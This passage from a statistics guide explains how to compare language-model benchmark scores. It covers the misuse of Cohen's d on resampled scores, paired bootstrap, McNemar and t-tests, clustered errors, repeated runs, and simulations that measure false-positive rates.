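On their second dataset, PTR scored 87.8 against 82.7 on macro-F1, for a d of 11.5. However, the test set contained only one example of one relation type, and Harbecke and colleagues note that it had a considerable influence on this score. Macro-F1 weights all 18 relation types equally, so that example can move the score by up to 5.6 points, more than the gap between the two systems. All five runs used the same example, so d doesn't reflect how much the scores depend on it.

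When d is computed across prompt variants, it depends on how sensitive the models are to the prompt. The range in the table comes from Dwivedi and Soni's five models, each tested with six different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over the six prompts, Gemini leads GPT-4o-mini by 3.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 14.2 points. Dividing these leads by the spread across prompts gives d values of 1.7 and 2.2. The second lead is nearly four times as large as the first, but its d is only moderately larger because the Llama model's scores range from 0.64 to 0.91, which inflates the denominator. With no examples in the prompt, the Llama model scores higher than Gemini. In a case like this, the separate scores are far more useful than d, because a user can choose the prompt that works.

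Psychologists met the same difficulty when they began averaging many responses per person, as a benchmark score averages over many items. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. People were about 16 milliseconds faster when a related word was flashed first. Single responses varied by 182 milliseconds, so d was 0.087. When the researchers averaged each person's responses before computing d, it came to 0.19 with 20 words, 0.39 with 80 and 0.87 with all 420. It grew almost exactly with the square root of the number of words, while the effect in milliseconds stayed the same. Brysbaert and Stevens conclude that anyone combining such studies has to know how many items went into each average.

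In *Five different “Cohen’s d” statistics for within-subject designs*, Westfall simulated one dataset of 25 people with 50 responses in each of two conditions, then computed d in five ways that published papers all call Cohen's d. The values ranged from 0.25 to 1.91. Dividing by the spread of single responses gives the lowest value, 0.25. Averaging each person's responses first gives 0.84, and dividing by the spread of the differences within each person gives 1.35. Applying a conversion formula meant for separate groups to a test on paired data gives 1.91, and he sees hardly any justification for doing this. He prefers to use the spread of single responses, because the result does not depend on the design and so can be compared between studies, and he asks authors to call the other quantities something else.

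### Where the labels came from

Jacob Cohen offered the labels "small", "medium" and "large" for effect sizes in his textbook on power analysis, the calculation of how many observations a study needs. A researcher planning a study has to assume an effect size before measuring it, and the labels supplied a default. Cohen warned that the terms were relative to the area of behavioural science and the research method, and that offering them at all was risky. He recommended them only when the researcher had no better basis for an estimate.

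Williams and Bornmann (2014), in *The substantive and practical significance of citation impact differences between institutions*, point out that if pupils in a new teaching programme are one grade level ahead, readers can understand the difference without Cohen's d. If the pupils are seven points ahead on an unfamiliar test, dividing that lead by the standard deviation at least gives some idea of how large it is.

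The labels make some sense when the denominator measures how much people differ. Brysbaert and Stevens put the typical effect in psychology at 0.4 and the height difference between men and women, which most readers can picture, at 2.3. On resampled scores from 10,000 questions, B's lead of 82% to 80% has a d of 5.1, more than twice the figure for height, though B gets only two more questions right in every hundred.

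Computing d on single answers avoids this inflation but makes ordinary improvements look tiny, because right-or-wrong marks vary so much. Halving a model's error rate from 20% to 10%, for example, gives a d of 0.28. In 1985, the psychologist Robert Abelson similarly observed that batting skill explains about 0.3% of the variation in whether a baseball player gets a hit on one attempt, yet matters a great deal over a season. An improvement with a small d can likewise matter a great deal to someone who sends a model thousands of requests.

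### For and against standardising

Dividing by a standard deviation is useful for combining and planning studies. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* covers both sides, and most of its arguments in favour concern these uses. Larry Hedges, who developed much of the statistical theory, defended standardised effects as a way to pool studies that measure the same thing on different scales. Changing the units, say from fractions to percentages, leaves d unchanged. Cohen wanted a unit-free number for calculating sample sizes. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* says that the uses that matter most to scientists themselves are planning follow-up studies and comparing effects across studies. The web book *Effect Sizes in Machine Learning* extends the pooling argument to averaging results over benchmarks with different units and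 difficulties.

However, the statistician John Tukey wrote in 1969 that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for preferring correlation coefficients to effects in their original units. Sander Greenland and other epidemiologists objected in 1986 that standardised coefficients depend heavily on the variance in the sample, and hence on the design of the study. The psychologist Thom Baguley added that unreliable measurements and a restricted range of participants also change the standard deviation, so a standardised effect carries over to other settings less well than it appears to. The article on sport science accepts standardised effects for specific purposes, but prefers raw units wherever readers can interpret them. Whether a fall of 5 mmHg in blood pressure is vital or trivial depends on the patient, and a doctor can't judge this from d.

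For benchmark scores the objections seem to me too strong to set aside by convention alone.

Readers already understand percentage points, so the main reason for standardising does not apply. An analyst who needs to combine benchmarks with different units can use d, provided that every d is calculated using the same kind of standard deviation.

### From 99.0% to 99.9% correct

Suppose one model answers 99.0% of requests correctly and another 99.9%. The standard deviations of their scores on single answers are 0.099 and 0.032, which pool to 0.074, so d is 0.009/0.074, or 0.12, which is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. In a million requests, though, the first model fails 10,000 times and the second 1,000 times. If each failure means a wrong payment or a call to a support line, using the second model removes nine tenths of the cost of failures.

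Computing d on resampled scores doesn't fix this. It would be about 3.9 with 1,000 questions and about 12 with 10,000, even though failures drop tenfold in both cases. The next table lists several alternatives for this pair of models and for A and B.

| Measure | 80% against 82% | 99.0% against 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Relative change in error rate | −10% | −90% |
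| Cohen's d, single answers | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cohen's h | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Paired d | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Cliff's delta, single answers | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Probability of superiority, single answers | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The raw difference is the best starting point for most comparisons because readers can convert it to extra correct answers per hundred and compare it with the smallest difference that matters. Near the top of the scale, it should be reported with the relative change in error rate, which is the new error rate minus the old one, divided by the old one. This measure is informative when failures cost money or do harm, but it is unstable when failures are rare. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will show no failures in 37% of 1,000-question tests and three or more in 8%. If the old count was ten failures, the apparent reduction could therefore easily be 100%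 or 70%. Reporting the counts shows readers how few failures the percentage is based on.

Cohen's h is an effect size for two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin√p₂ − 2 arcsin√p₁

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 52% gives an h of 0.04, and a rise from 98% to 100% gives 0.28. *In-Context Neurofeedback* gives the standard error of h as √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). This doesn't depend on the scores, so h is convenient for deciding how many questions a comparison needs. For A and B, with 500 questions each, h is 0.05 with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17. Ackerman and colleagues use h for right-or-wrong marks when the two models answered different questions. As a description of size, h adds little to d. Williams and Bornmann found the two almost identical on their data, and even at 99.9% h stays below "small".

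Paired d is the average difference between two models on each shared question, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The scores of A and B don't determine it. If B gets right everything that A gets right and ten more questions besides, paired d is 0.14. If the two models disagree as often as their scores allow, on 190 questions, it is 0.03. When the two sets of marks have equal standard deviations and a correlation r,

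paired d = d / √(2(1 − r))

so it equals ordinary d at a correlation of 0.5 and exceeds it above that. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* puts the ratio at about 1.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 2 for 0.9.

Within one study, paired d can be larger in magnitude than ordinary d on one measure and smaller on another. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) reports a four-person trial of a system that helps users write prompts. For prompt completeness, ordinary d was 9.69 and paired d was 5.38, while for user workload they were −2.60 and −3.95. The researchers relied mainly on how many of the four people changed in the same direction, a count that is "not inflatable by a small denominator". That is sensible with four people, although even four out of four is weak evidence.

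Statisticians disagree about when paired d is a good summary. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* favours measures that include the correlation for research questions about changes within individuals, whereas Westfall would avoid them because they depend on the design. Authors can also report both versions, as *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* does for experiments on words and colours. For benchmarks, paired d is most useful in planning, because multiplying it by √n gives the paired t-statistic. The same calculation can expose mistakes. An example report in *Effect Sizes in Machine Learning* gives a paired d of 0.42 over 20 random seeds and a p-value of 0.004, but that d and sample size imply a t of 1.88 and a p-value of about 0.08.

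The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen value from one group exceeds one from the other, counting ties as half. Cliff's delta is the chance that it is higher minus the chance that it is lower, so it runs from −1 to 1. Both depend only on the order of the values, so they suit ratings, waiting times and skewed counts. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking language models which brands they recommend, favors Cliff's delta for that reason and describes ordinary d as misleading for its data, which are skewed counts with many zeros. Cliff's delta has no advantage for right-or-wrong marks because it equals the raw difference, which is 0.02 for A and B.

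The probability of superiority, when computed on fresh runs, is the chance that one run of B will outscore one run of A. For the one-point lead that Harbecke and colleagues observed, it is about 98% if the scores follow a normal curve. When computed on resampled scores, it has the same defect as d. For A and B it is 79%, and Cliff's delta is 0.58, well above the 0.474 that *The Dice Roll Method* gives as the conventional threshold for "large". But 79% is just 1 minus half the p-value of 0.42, and it would approach 100% on a longer benchmark with the same two scores.

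## Tests whose answer does not depend on the number of simulations

Models A and B answered the same 500 questions, but their totals of 400 and 410 don't show which questions each model got right. A better comparison uses each model's mark on each question. Suppose the marks were as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
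| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The two models got the same mark on 430 questions. B's 2-point lead comes from the other 70, of which B got 40 right and A got 30. Several standard tests use the pair of marks for each question, and in all of them the sample size is 500, however many scores a computer simulates. Much of the current advice on applying these tests to language models comes from Miller, who drew heavily on the literature on experiment design.

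### The paired bootstrap interval

The analyst with 200,000 resampled scores per model drew questions separately for A and for B. A paired bootstrap uses each draw of questions for both models.

1. Draw 500 question numbers at random, putting each back before the next draw.
2. Score both models on the drawn questions and subtract A's score from B's.
3. Repeat this M times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the M differences. This is the standard error of the observed difference, and the 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 times that figure.

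For A and B the standard deviation is 1.67 percentage points, so the interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the M differences give almost the same interval. The procedure also works for more than two systems. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, a 2025 paper on training models with little text, used each draw of questions for every method and averaged over training seeds before taking differences.

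Step 4 does not divide by √M. Davison (2021), in *Bootstrap Methods and their Application*, separates two kinds of error. Statistical error arises because the 500 questions only resemble the wider pool, and simulation error arises because M is finite. A larger M reduces only simulation error. The table shows this for A and B, in percentage points.

| Resamples (M) | Half-width of the interval | Typical simulation error in the half-width | Half-width after wrongly dividing by √M |
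|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 200,000 | 3.3 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The last column measures only how precisely the resampling reproduces the observed lead of 2 points, which we already know. Davison recommends at least 200 resamples to estimate a standard deviation and preferably 1,000 or more for the ends of a 95% interval. Using 200,000 here does no harm but adds almost nothing.

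### The bootstrap p-value

The resampled differences centre on 2 points, but a p-value must be calculated from the distribution that would arise if the true difference were zero. Boos (2003), in *Introduction to the Bootstrap World*, warns that analysts who know how to bootstrap a standard error often miss this requirement. If they compare the observed statistic with resamples that still contain the observed difference, the test has almost no power to detect real differences.

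The remedy is to shift the data before resampling. B's mark minus A's mark is 1, 0 or −1 on each question, and averages 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 from all 500 differences makes their average zero. The computer then draws 500 of the shifted differences at random, averages them, and repeats this M times. If r of these averages are at least 2 points from zero in either direction, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (M + 1)

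With M at 9,999, r would be about 2,560 and the p-value about 0.26. Raising M to 200,000 would leave the p-value at about 0.26. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this test in a free software package for comparing language models.

The added 1s are justified because, if the two models are equally good, the observed difference is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the M simulated ones. When all the values are ranked by size, it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places, so the probability that r or fewer simulated values exceed it is (r + 1)/(M + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives formal proofs and shows that adding the 1s amounts to counting the observed data as one of the draws.

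Without the correction, p would be r/M, which is 0 whenever no simulated difference is as large as the observed one. A p-value of 0 is never valid, because even when the models are equal, the observed difference will be the largest of all M + 1 values with probability 1/(M + 1). With the correction, the smallest possible p-value from 999 draws is 0.001. Raising M lowers this minimum, but doesn't push the p-value towards zero when the evidence is weak.

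*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how the uncorrected formula can produce false positives. Suppose a geneticist tests 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, using 1,000 random relabellings of the samples for each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly 0, and no adjustment for multiple testing can remove them, because multiplying 0 by any number gives 0.

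Boos nevertheless prefers r/M, and for a single test with a large M the choice hardly matters. At the 5% level, r/M gives a false-positive rate of 5.9% with 100 draws and 5.1% with 1,000. These figures and the exact formula assume that the draws come from the true null distribution. A bootstrap estimates that distribution from the 500 questions, so its p-value is approximate even with the correction.

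### The paired t-test

The paired t-test uses the same 500 differences but needs no simulation.

| B's mark minus A's | Questions | Squared distance from the mean of 0.02 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.9604 | 38.4 |
| 0 | 430 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 30 | 1.0404 | 31.2 |
| All | 500 | | 69.8 |

Dividing 69.8 by 499 gives a variance of 0.140 and a standard deviation of 0.374. The standard error of the average difference is 0.374/√500, or 0.0167, the same 1.67 points that the bootstrap found. The test statistic is

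t = 0.02 / 0.0167 = 1.20

With 499 degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of 0.23. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple average scores because this formula is sufficient. The bootstrap is more useful for scores that are not plain averages over questions, such as macro-F1. The t-test also works when answers earn partial credit or when each question's score is an average over several runs.

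### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is designed for right-or-wrong marks and uses only the questions on which the models disagree. For A and B, these are the 40 and the 30 questions in the table of marks.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Only B right (b) | 40 |
| Only A right (c) | 30 |
| Disagreements (b + c) | 70 |
| Expected for each model if they are equally good | 35 |

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability that 70 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30, which is 0.28. *MameLoshnLM*, a 2026 paper on a Yiddish language model, uses this version. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, also from 2026, uses an approximation:

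χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (10 − 1)² / 70 = 1.16

Comparing this to the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom also gives 0.28. The 1 in the numerator is a continuity correction, which accounts for counts moving in whole steps. Chandrahas's package uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and the approximation otherwise.

The 430 questions on which A and B agree do not affect the p-value, so a long benchmark can still provide little evidence. Six disagreements that all favour one model give a p-value of 0.03, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or 50,000. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, a 2026 comparison on medical exam questions, cautions that a significant result can therefore depend on just a few questions.

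Wang shows why the bootstrap nearly always agrees with the sign test, which is another name for McNemar's test. Both compare b − c with an estimate of how much it varies by chance. The variance is b + c in McNemar's test and b + c − (b − c)²/n in the bootstrap, or 70 and 69.8 for A and B. The p-values differ mainly because of rounding to whole questions. The t-test (p = 0.23) treats the lead as continuous. The lead moves one question at a time in the bootstrap (p = 0.26) and two at a time in McNemar's test (p = 0.28), because there an extra win for one model is a win lost by the other.

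This near-agreement helps check published results. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model*, a 2026 paper on visual reasoning, reports a 2.3-point lead with a paired bootstrap interval from 0.7 to 3.9 and an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0265. Both results are significant, but the interval implies a p-value of about 0.005. The bootstrap kept the proportion of each question category fixed, which can narrow an interval, but the discrepancy is large enough to investigate.

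### How much pairing helps

The more closely two models agree on which questions are hard, the more pairing helps. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × Corr)

where Corr is the correlation between the two models' marks. The correlation for A and B is 0.55, which reduces the standard error from 2.48 points to 1.67. The next table keeps their scores at 80% and 82% but varies how often they disagree.

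| Only B right / only A right | Correlation | 95% interval for B's lead | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.94 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.002 |
| 40 / 30 | 0.55 | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0.28 |
| 82 / 72 | 0.00 | −2.9 to 6.9 | 0.47 |
| 100 / 90 | −0.23 | −3.4 to 7.4 | 0.51 |

The same two scores can therefore be strong evidence that B is better or hardly any evidence. Readers who have only the scores cannot tell which, so Miller asks authors to publish the correlation or the paired standard error.

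When the two models have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − Corr, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third because of an arithmetic error. Because of the same error, Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take 969 questions, but the stated assumptions give about 730.

A correlation of 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for many benchmarks. In comparisons of over 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, as it would be at that correlation. When a paper reports only scores, readers can therefore use the standard error of one model's score as a quick estimate of the standard error of the difference. For model A this estimate is 1.79 points, not far from the 1.67 in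 the example.

On *DRBENCHER*, a 2026 benchmark of 268 questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gave a p-value of 0.243, while treating the two scores as independent would give about 0.62. Pairing therefore strengthened the evidence, but not enough to establish a difference. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (also 2026) deliberately ignores the pairing in some comparisons, on the grounds that wider intervals are more cautious. Ignoring the pairing does widen the intervals when the paired scores are positively correlated, but it also makes real differences easier to miss.

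### Related questions

All of these tests assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating each question into several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. The analyst adds up the deviations from the average difference within each group before squaring them:

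SE_clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations)² )

If the deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error rises. If they are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the standard error is close to the one from the ordinary formula. Suppose the 500 questions came from 100 passages with five questions each. If the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of B's lead would rise from 1.67 to about 2.2 points. If the differences were identical within each passage, it would be about 3.7 points, because there would be only 100 independent observations.

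Miller measured the effect on real scores of Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

These standard errors are for single models. The formula also applies to the difference between two models, but the adjustment may be smaller because the effects of passages that are hard for both partly cancel.

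A bootstrap can handle related questions by resampling whole groups. The rheumatology study used each question in both Spanish and English, and its 2,000 resamples kept the two versions together. The basic form of McNemar's test does not account for such groups. *MameLoshnLM* applies it to individual words, so the p-values are likely to be too small if the models' errors cluster within sentences.

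Questions made from the same template also form a group. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 school maths problems into templates and fills each with new names and numbers 50 times. This gives 50 test sets of 100 questions, all made from the same 100 templates. A model's scores varied less between these sets than they would if the questions were independent, probably because the sets share templates. A t-test on the 50 scores would treat them as independent samples of maths problems, but the benchmark contains only one sample of 100 problems.

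### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

Running each model K times and averaging its marks on each question gives a more precise comparison. For a difference between two models, Miller's split of the variance becomes

SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers vary on a given question. As with a single model's score, more runs reduce only the error from variation between answers. The analyst should average the K marks for each question and then apply the paired t-test to the n averages. Entering all K × n answers as separate observations would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale.

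Wang's measurements show that this can make a large difference. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a lead of about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The benefit is greatest for two versions of the same model, for which nearly the same questions are hard. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from generating new answers.

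When ω² is estimated from a small number K of answers per question, the averages still contain some of the variation between answers, so the questions appear to differ more than they do. The correction subtracts σ_A²/K and σ_B²/K from the variance of the observed average differences. When Wang left out this correction on MATH500, with five answers per question, the estimates were typically wrong by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

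Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove variation between answers. For example, a model's chance of success on true-or-false questions might be spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between answers falls from 1/6 to 0, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang observed something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The choice of questions contributed more of the variance at a temperature of 0.2 and new answers contributed more at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

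Taking a majority vote over several runs, as *DRBENCHER* does with three, also reduces variation, but the test then compares the models' most common answers instead of their single answers. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time can be right almost always if users take the most common of many answers. The vote is appropriate if users will take the most common answer in practice.

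### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on similar questions

The variance to use in the test depends on what the analyst wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines two quantities the analyst might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on all the questions that could have been included, of which the benchmark is a sample.

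The formula for generalized accuracy includes ω², but for benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so ω² drops out and only the variation between answers remains. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for B's lead over A under each measure, in percentage points. It assumes that the choice of questions accounts for a fifth of the variance in a single-run comparison, roughly the most that Wang typically found on MATH500.

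| Fresh runs per model (K) | On these 500 questions | On similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.007 | 1.5 |

If B's lead stayed at 2 points, ten runs per model would be enough to make it significant both on these 500 questions and for similar questions. A 1-point lead would be significant on these 500 questions after ten runs, but no number of runs would make it significant for similar questions. An analyst with only one run per model cannot separate the two kinds of variance. The paired tests above then include both, which is correct for similar questions and somewhat too cautious for the fixed list of 500.

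Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). They compared the usual formulas with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of every language model and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest form, such a model is

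log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer and the difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, presents the results for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. The usual standard error, from the spread of marks divided by √n, was much too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy it was valid, but several runs per question gave narrower intervals and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

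The mixed model's extra precision depends on assumptions about ability and difficulty that analysts can only partly check. When two AI models answer the same hundreds of questions, a paired t-test removes much of the shared difficulty without those assumptions. Mixed models are more useful for showing where the variation comes from. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a group of language models averaged about 83%. On the table-reading task, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logical fallacies task, but their performance varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the fallacies task, while the table task would benefit more from extra questions.

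Some claims extend beyond similar questions to other languages or subjects, which adds another source of variance. When Sälevä and colleagues tested four models on question answering, each model's score varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points. Within a language, using different questions and generating new answers together contributed only about 0.7 to 1.5 points on average. Differences between models also varied by language. Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B were 20.4 points apart in Hindi and 6.4 points in German, with the order reversed. Both gaps were many times their standard errors, but for a claim about languages in general, each language counts as one observation.

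## Simulation experiments with models known to be equal

For models A and B, the paired tests give p-values between 0.23 and 0.28, while Welch's test on 200,000 resampled scores gives a p-value of practically zero. We can't tell from real benchmark results which kind of test to trust, because nobody knows the true difference between two real models. In a simulation, the experimenter sets that difference by choosing each model's chance of answering each question correctly. They then generate marks from those chances, apply the test, and repeat this thousands of times. If the models have identical chances, every significant result is a false positive, and a sound test at the 5% level should produce one about 5% of the time. If one model is better by a known amount, the share of significant results is the test's power.

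Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, call this known truth a key strength of simulation and warn against assuming that data resampled from a trial with a non-significant result contain no effect. Resamples of the 500 marks of A and B, for example, centre on a 2-point lead, so the experimenter has to build in the equality.

Running many simulations is useful here because the goal is to estimate the test's error rate. With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated false-positive rate near 5% has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

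### An exact copy and a copy one point better

In May 2026, cstorm125 simulated a common situation in which a team adapts an existing model to a language or profession and reports a gain of a percentage point or less. The benchmark has 4,000 questions. The base model always answers about 42% of them correctly and always fails about 28%. On the rest, its chance of success ranges from 20% to 80%, so its true accuracy is about 57%. One adapted model is a copy of the base model. The other is a copy that always correctly answers 40 of the questions the base model always fails, which gives it a true lead of 1 percentage point.

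Each model answers every question eight times. cstorm125 generated 2,000 such benchmarks and applied six methods to each. Two of the methods use composite runs built from the eight recorded answers. The bootstrap methods all use 30 resampled scores per model. The intervals in the table are for the comparison with the better copy.

| Method | False positives, exact copy | Power, 1-point lead | Median 95% interval, in points |
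|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test on one run | 4.9% | 38.5% | ±1.17 |
| Paired t-test on 8-run averages | 4.8% | 99.5% | ±0.50 |
| 30 fresh runs per model | 6.1% | 100.0% | ±0.20 |
| Questions resampled separately for each model | 0.0% | 0.3% | ±1.88 |
| Composites, using their standard deviation | 0.0% | 42.6% | ±1.05 |
| Composites, standard deviation divided by √30 | 40.2% | 100.0% | ±0.19 |

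The last method treats the 30 composites as 30 new observations, and it declared the exact copy different from the base model 40.2% of the time. Its interval is nearly the same width as the one from 30 fresh runs, so a reader who sees "±0.2 points" in a paper cannot tell whether the model answered the questions 30 times. In an example cstorm125 picked to show the failure, the base model scored 55.2% and its copy 55.8%, each with a margin of 0.12 points.

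The paired t-test used the same eight runs and detected the 1-point lead almost every time, without the extra false positives. McNemar's test also avoided them but used only one run. It detected the lead in two of five preliminary trials, and both times the observed lead was about 2 points, double the true one. A single-run lead had to exceed about 1.2 points to be significant, so the test could detect the 1-point lead only when chance made the observed lead larger.

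The 6.1% for fresh runs is slightly high because cstorm125 used the normal threshold of 1.96. The correct threshold for 30 differences is 2.05, and using 1.96 instead should give about 6.0%.

### Why the rate was 40% and not 72%

The general formula for resampled questions gives a false-positive rate of 72% with 30 scores per model. cstorm125 kept the questions fixed and resampled only the answers from eight real runs. Let v be the variance of a single run's score on those questions.

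1. The average of eight real runs has an error variance of v/8.
2. The composites vary around that average with a variance of about 7v/8. This is slightly less than v because eight recorded answers to a question understate how much the answers vary.
3. The test assumes that the average of M composites has a variance of 7v/(8M). The actual variance is v/8 + 7v/(8M).
4. Dividing the actual variance by the assumed one gives the variance of the test statistic, 1 + M/7.

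At M = 30 that variance is 5.3, compared with 31 for resampled questions. The normal curve then gives a false-positive rate of 39%. Accounting for the spread being estimated from 30 composites raises the rate to 40%, which is consistent with the simulation.

With K real runs, the variance is 1 + M/(K − 1), so collecting more real runs lowers it, but generating more composites raises it again. The next table applies this formula, using the normal curve.

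| Composites per model (M) | False-positive rate with 8 real runs | With 30 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | 17% |
| 100 | 62% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 92% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 98% |

At 200,000 composites, the rate is therefore close to 100% here too. cstorm125's 40% reflects the modest choice of 30.

### Methods that are too cautious

Resampling the questions separately for each model produced no false positives, but it also missed the real lead 99.7% of the time. Most questions in this benchmark are either easy for both models or impossible for both. When each model gets its own random draw, one may get more easy questions than the other. The bootstrap counts this as uncertainty about the difference and puts the standard error at about 0.97 points. The eight-run averages of the base model and its exact copy differ with a standard deviation of only 0.20 points,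 because both answered the same questions. A true 1-point lead would have to be measured as about 1.9 points to count as significant. As cstorm125 notes, a paired bootstrap avoids this problem.

The composites without the division by √30 are too conservative for another reason. Their standard deviation measures how much single runs vary, but the scores being compared are averages of eight runs.

Engineers at Indeed found the same fault in one of the five bootstrap strategies they compared in July 2026. They simulated one model that sorts texts into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. They varied the number of texts and runs, generated 2,000 datasets for each combination, and drew 5,000 resamples from each dataset. They checked how often the 95% interval contained 70%. A sound interval misses the true value 5% of the time, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 5%. The table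 shows the results for 200 texts, where each text counts as one question.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage, 2 runs | Coverage, 3 runs | Coverage, 5 runs | Half-width with 5 runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, keeping all runs | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 3.0 |
| Questions, then runs within each question | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 3.9 |
| Questions, with one random run for each | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 6.3 |
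| Questions, with the most common answer for each | 95.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.5 |

The fifth strategy, an ordinary bootstrap of one run per question, had 96.0% coverage and a half-width of 6.3 points. Picking one random run per question from five gives an interval as wide as having only one run, so the four additional runs do not narrow it. The score at the centre of the interval is still an average over all five runs, although people might choose this method because users will see only one answer.

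The last strategy in the table fails because it estimates the accuracy of the most common answer instead of the accuracy of a single run. If there are only two possible answers and each run has a 70% chance of being right, the most common of three answers is right about 78% of the time, and an interval around 78% will usually exclude 70%. More data makes this worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With five runs, coverage was 0.4% for 100 texts and 0.0% for 200. With two runs, the method works only because Indeed broke ties at random, which is equivalent to using a single run.

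### Separately trained models

Researchers used models known to be equal to check statistical tests long before language models became popular. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, from 1998, compares five tests by how often they find a difference between learning algorithms when there is none. One of them is a paired t-test on the results of several random divisions of a dataset into training and test examples. The divisions reuse the same examples, so they are not independent repetitions of an experiment. The article concludes that this test often gives false positives and that nobody should use it.

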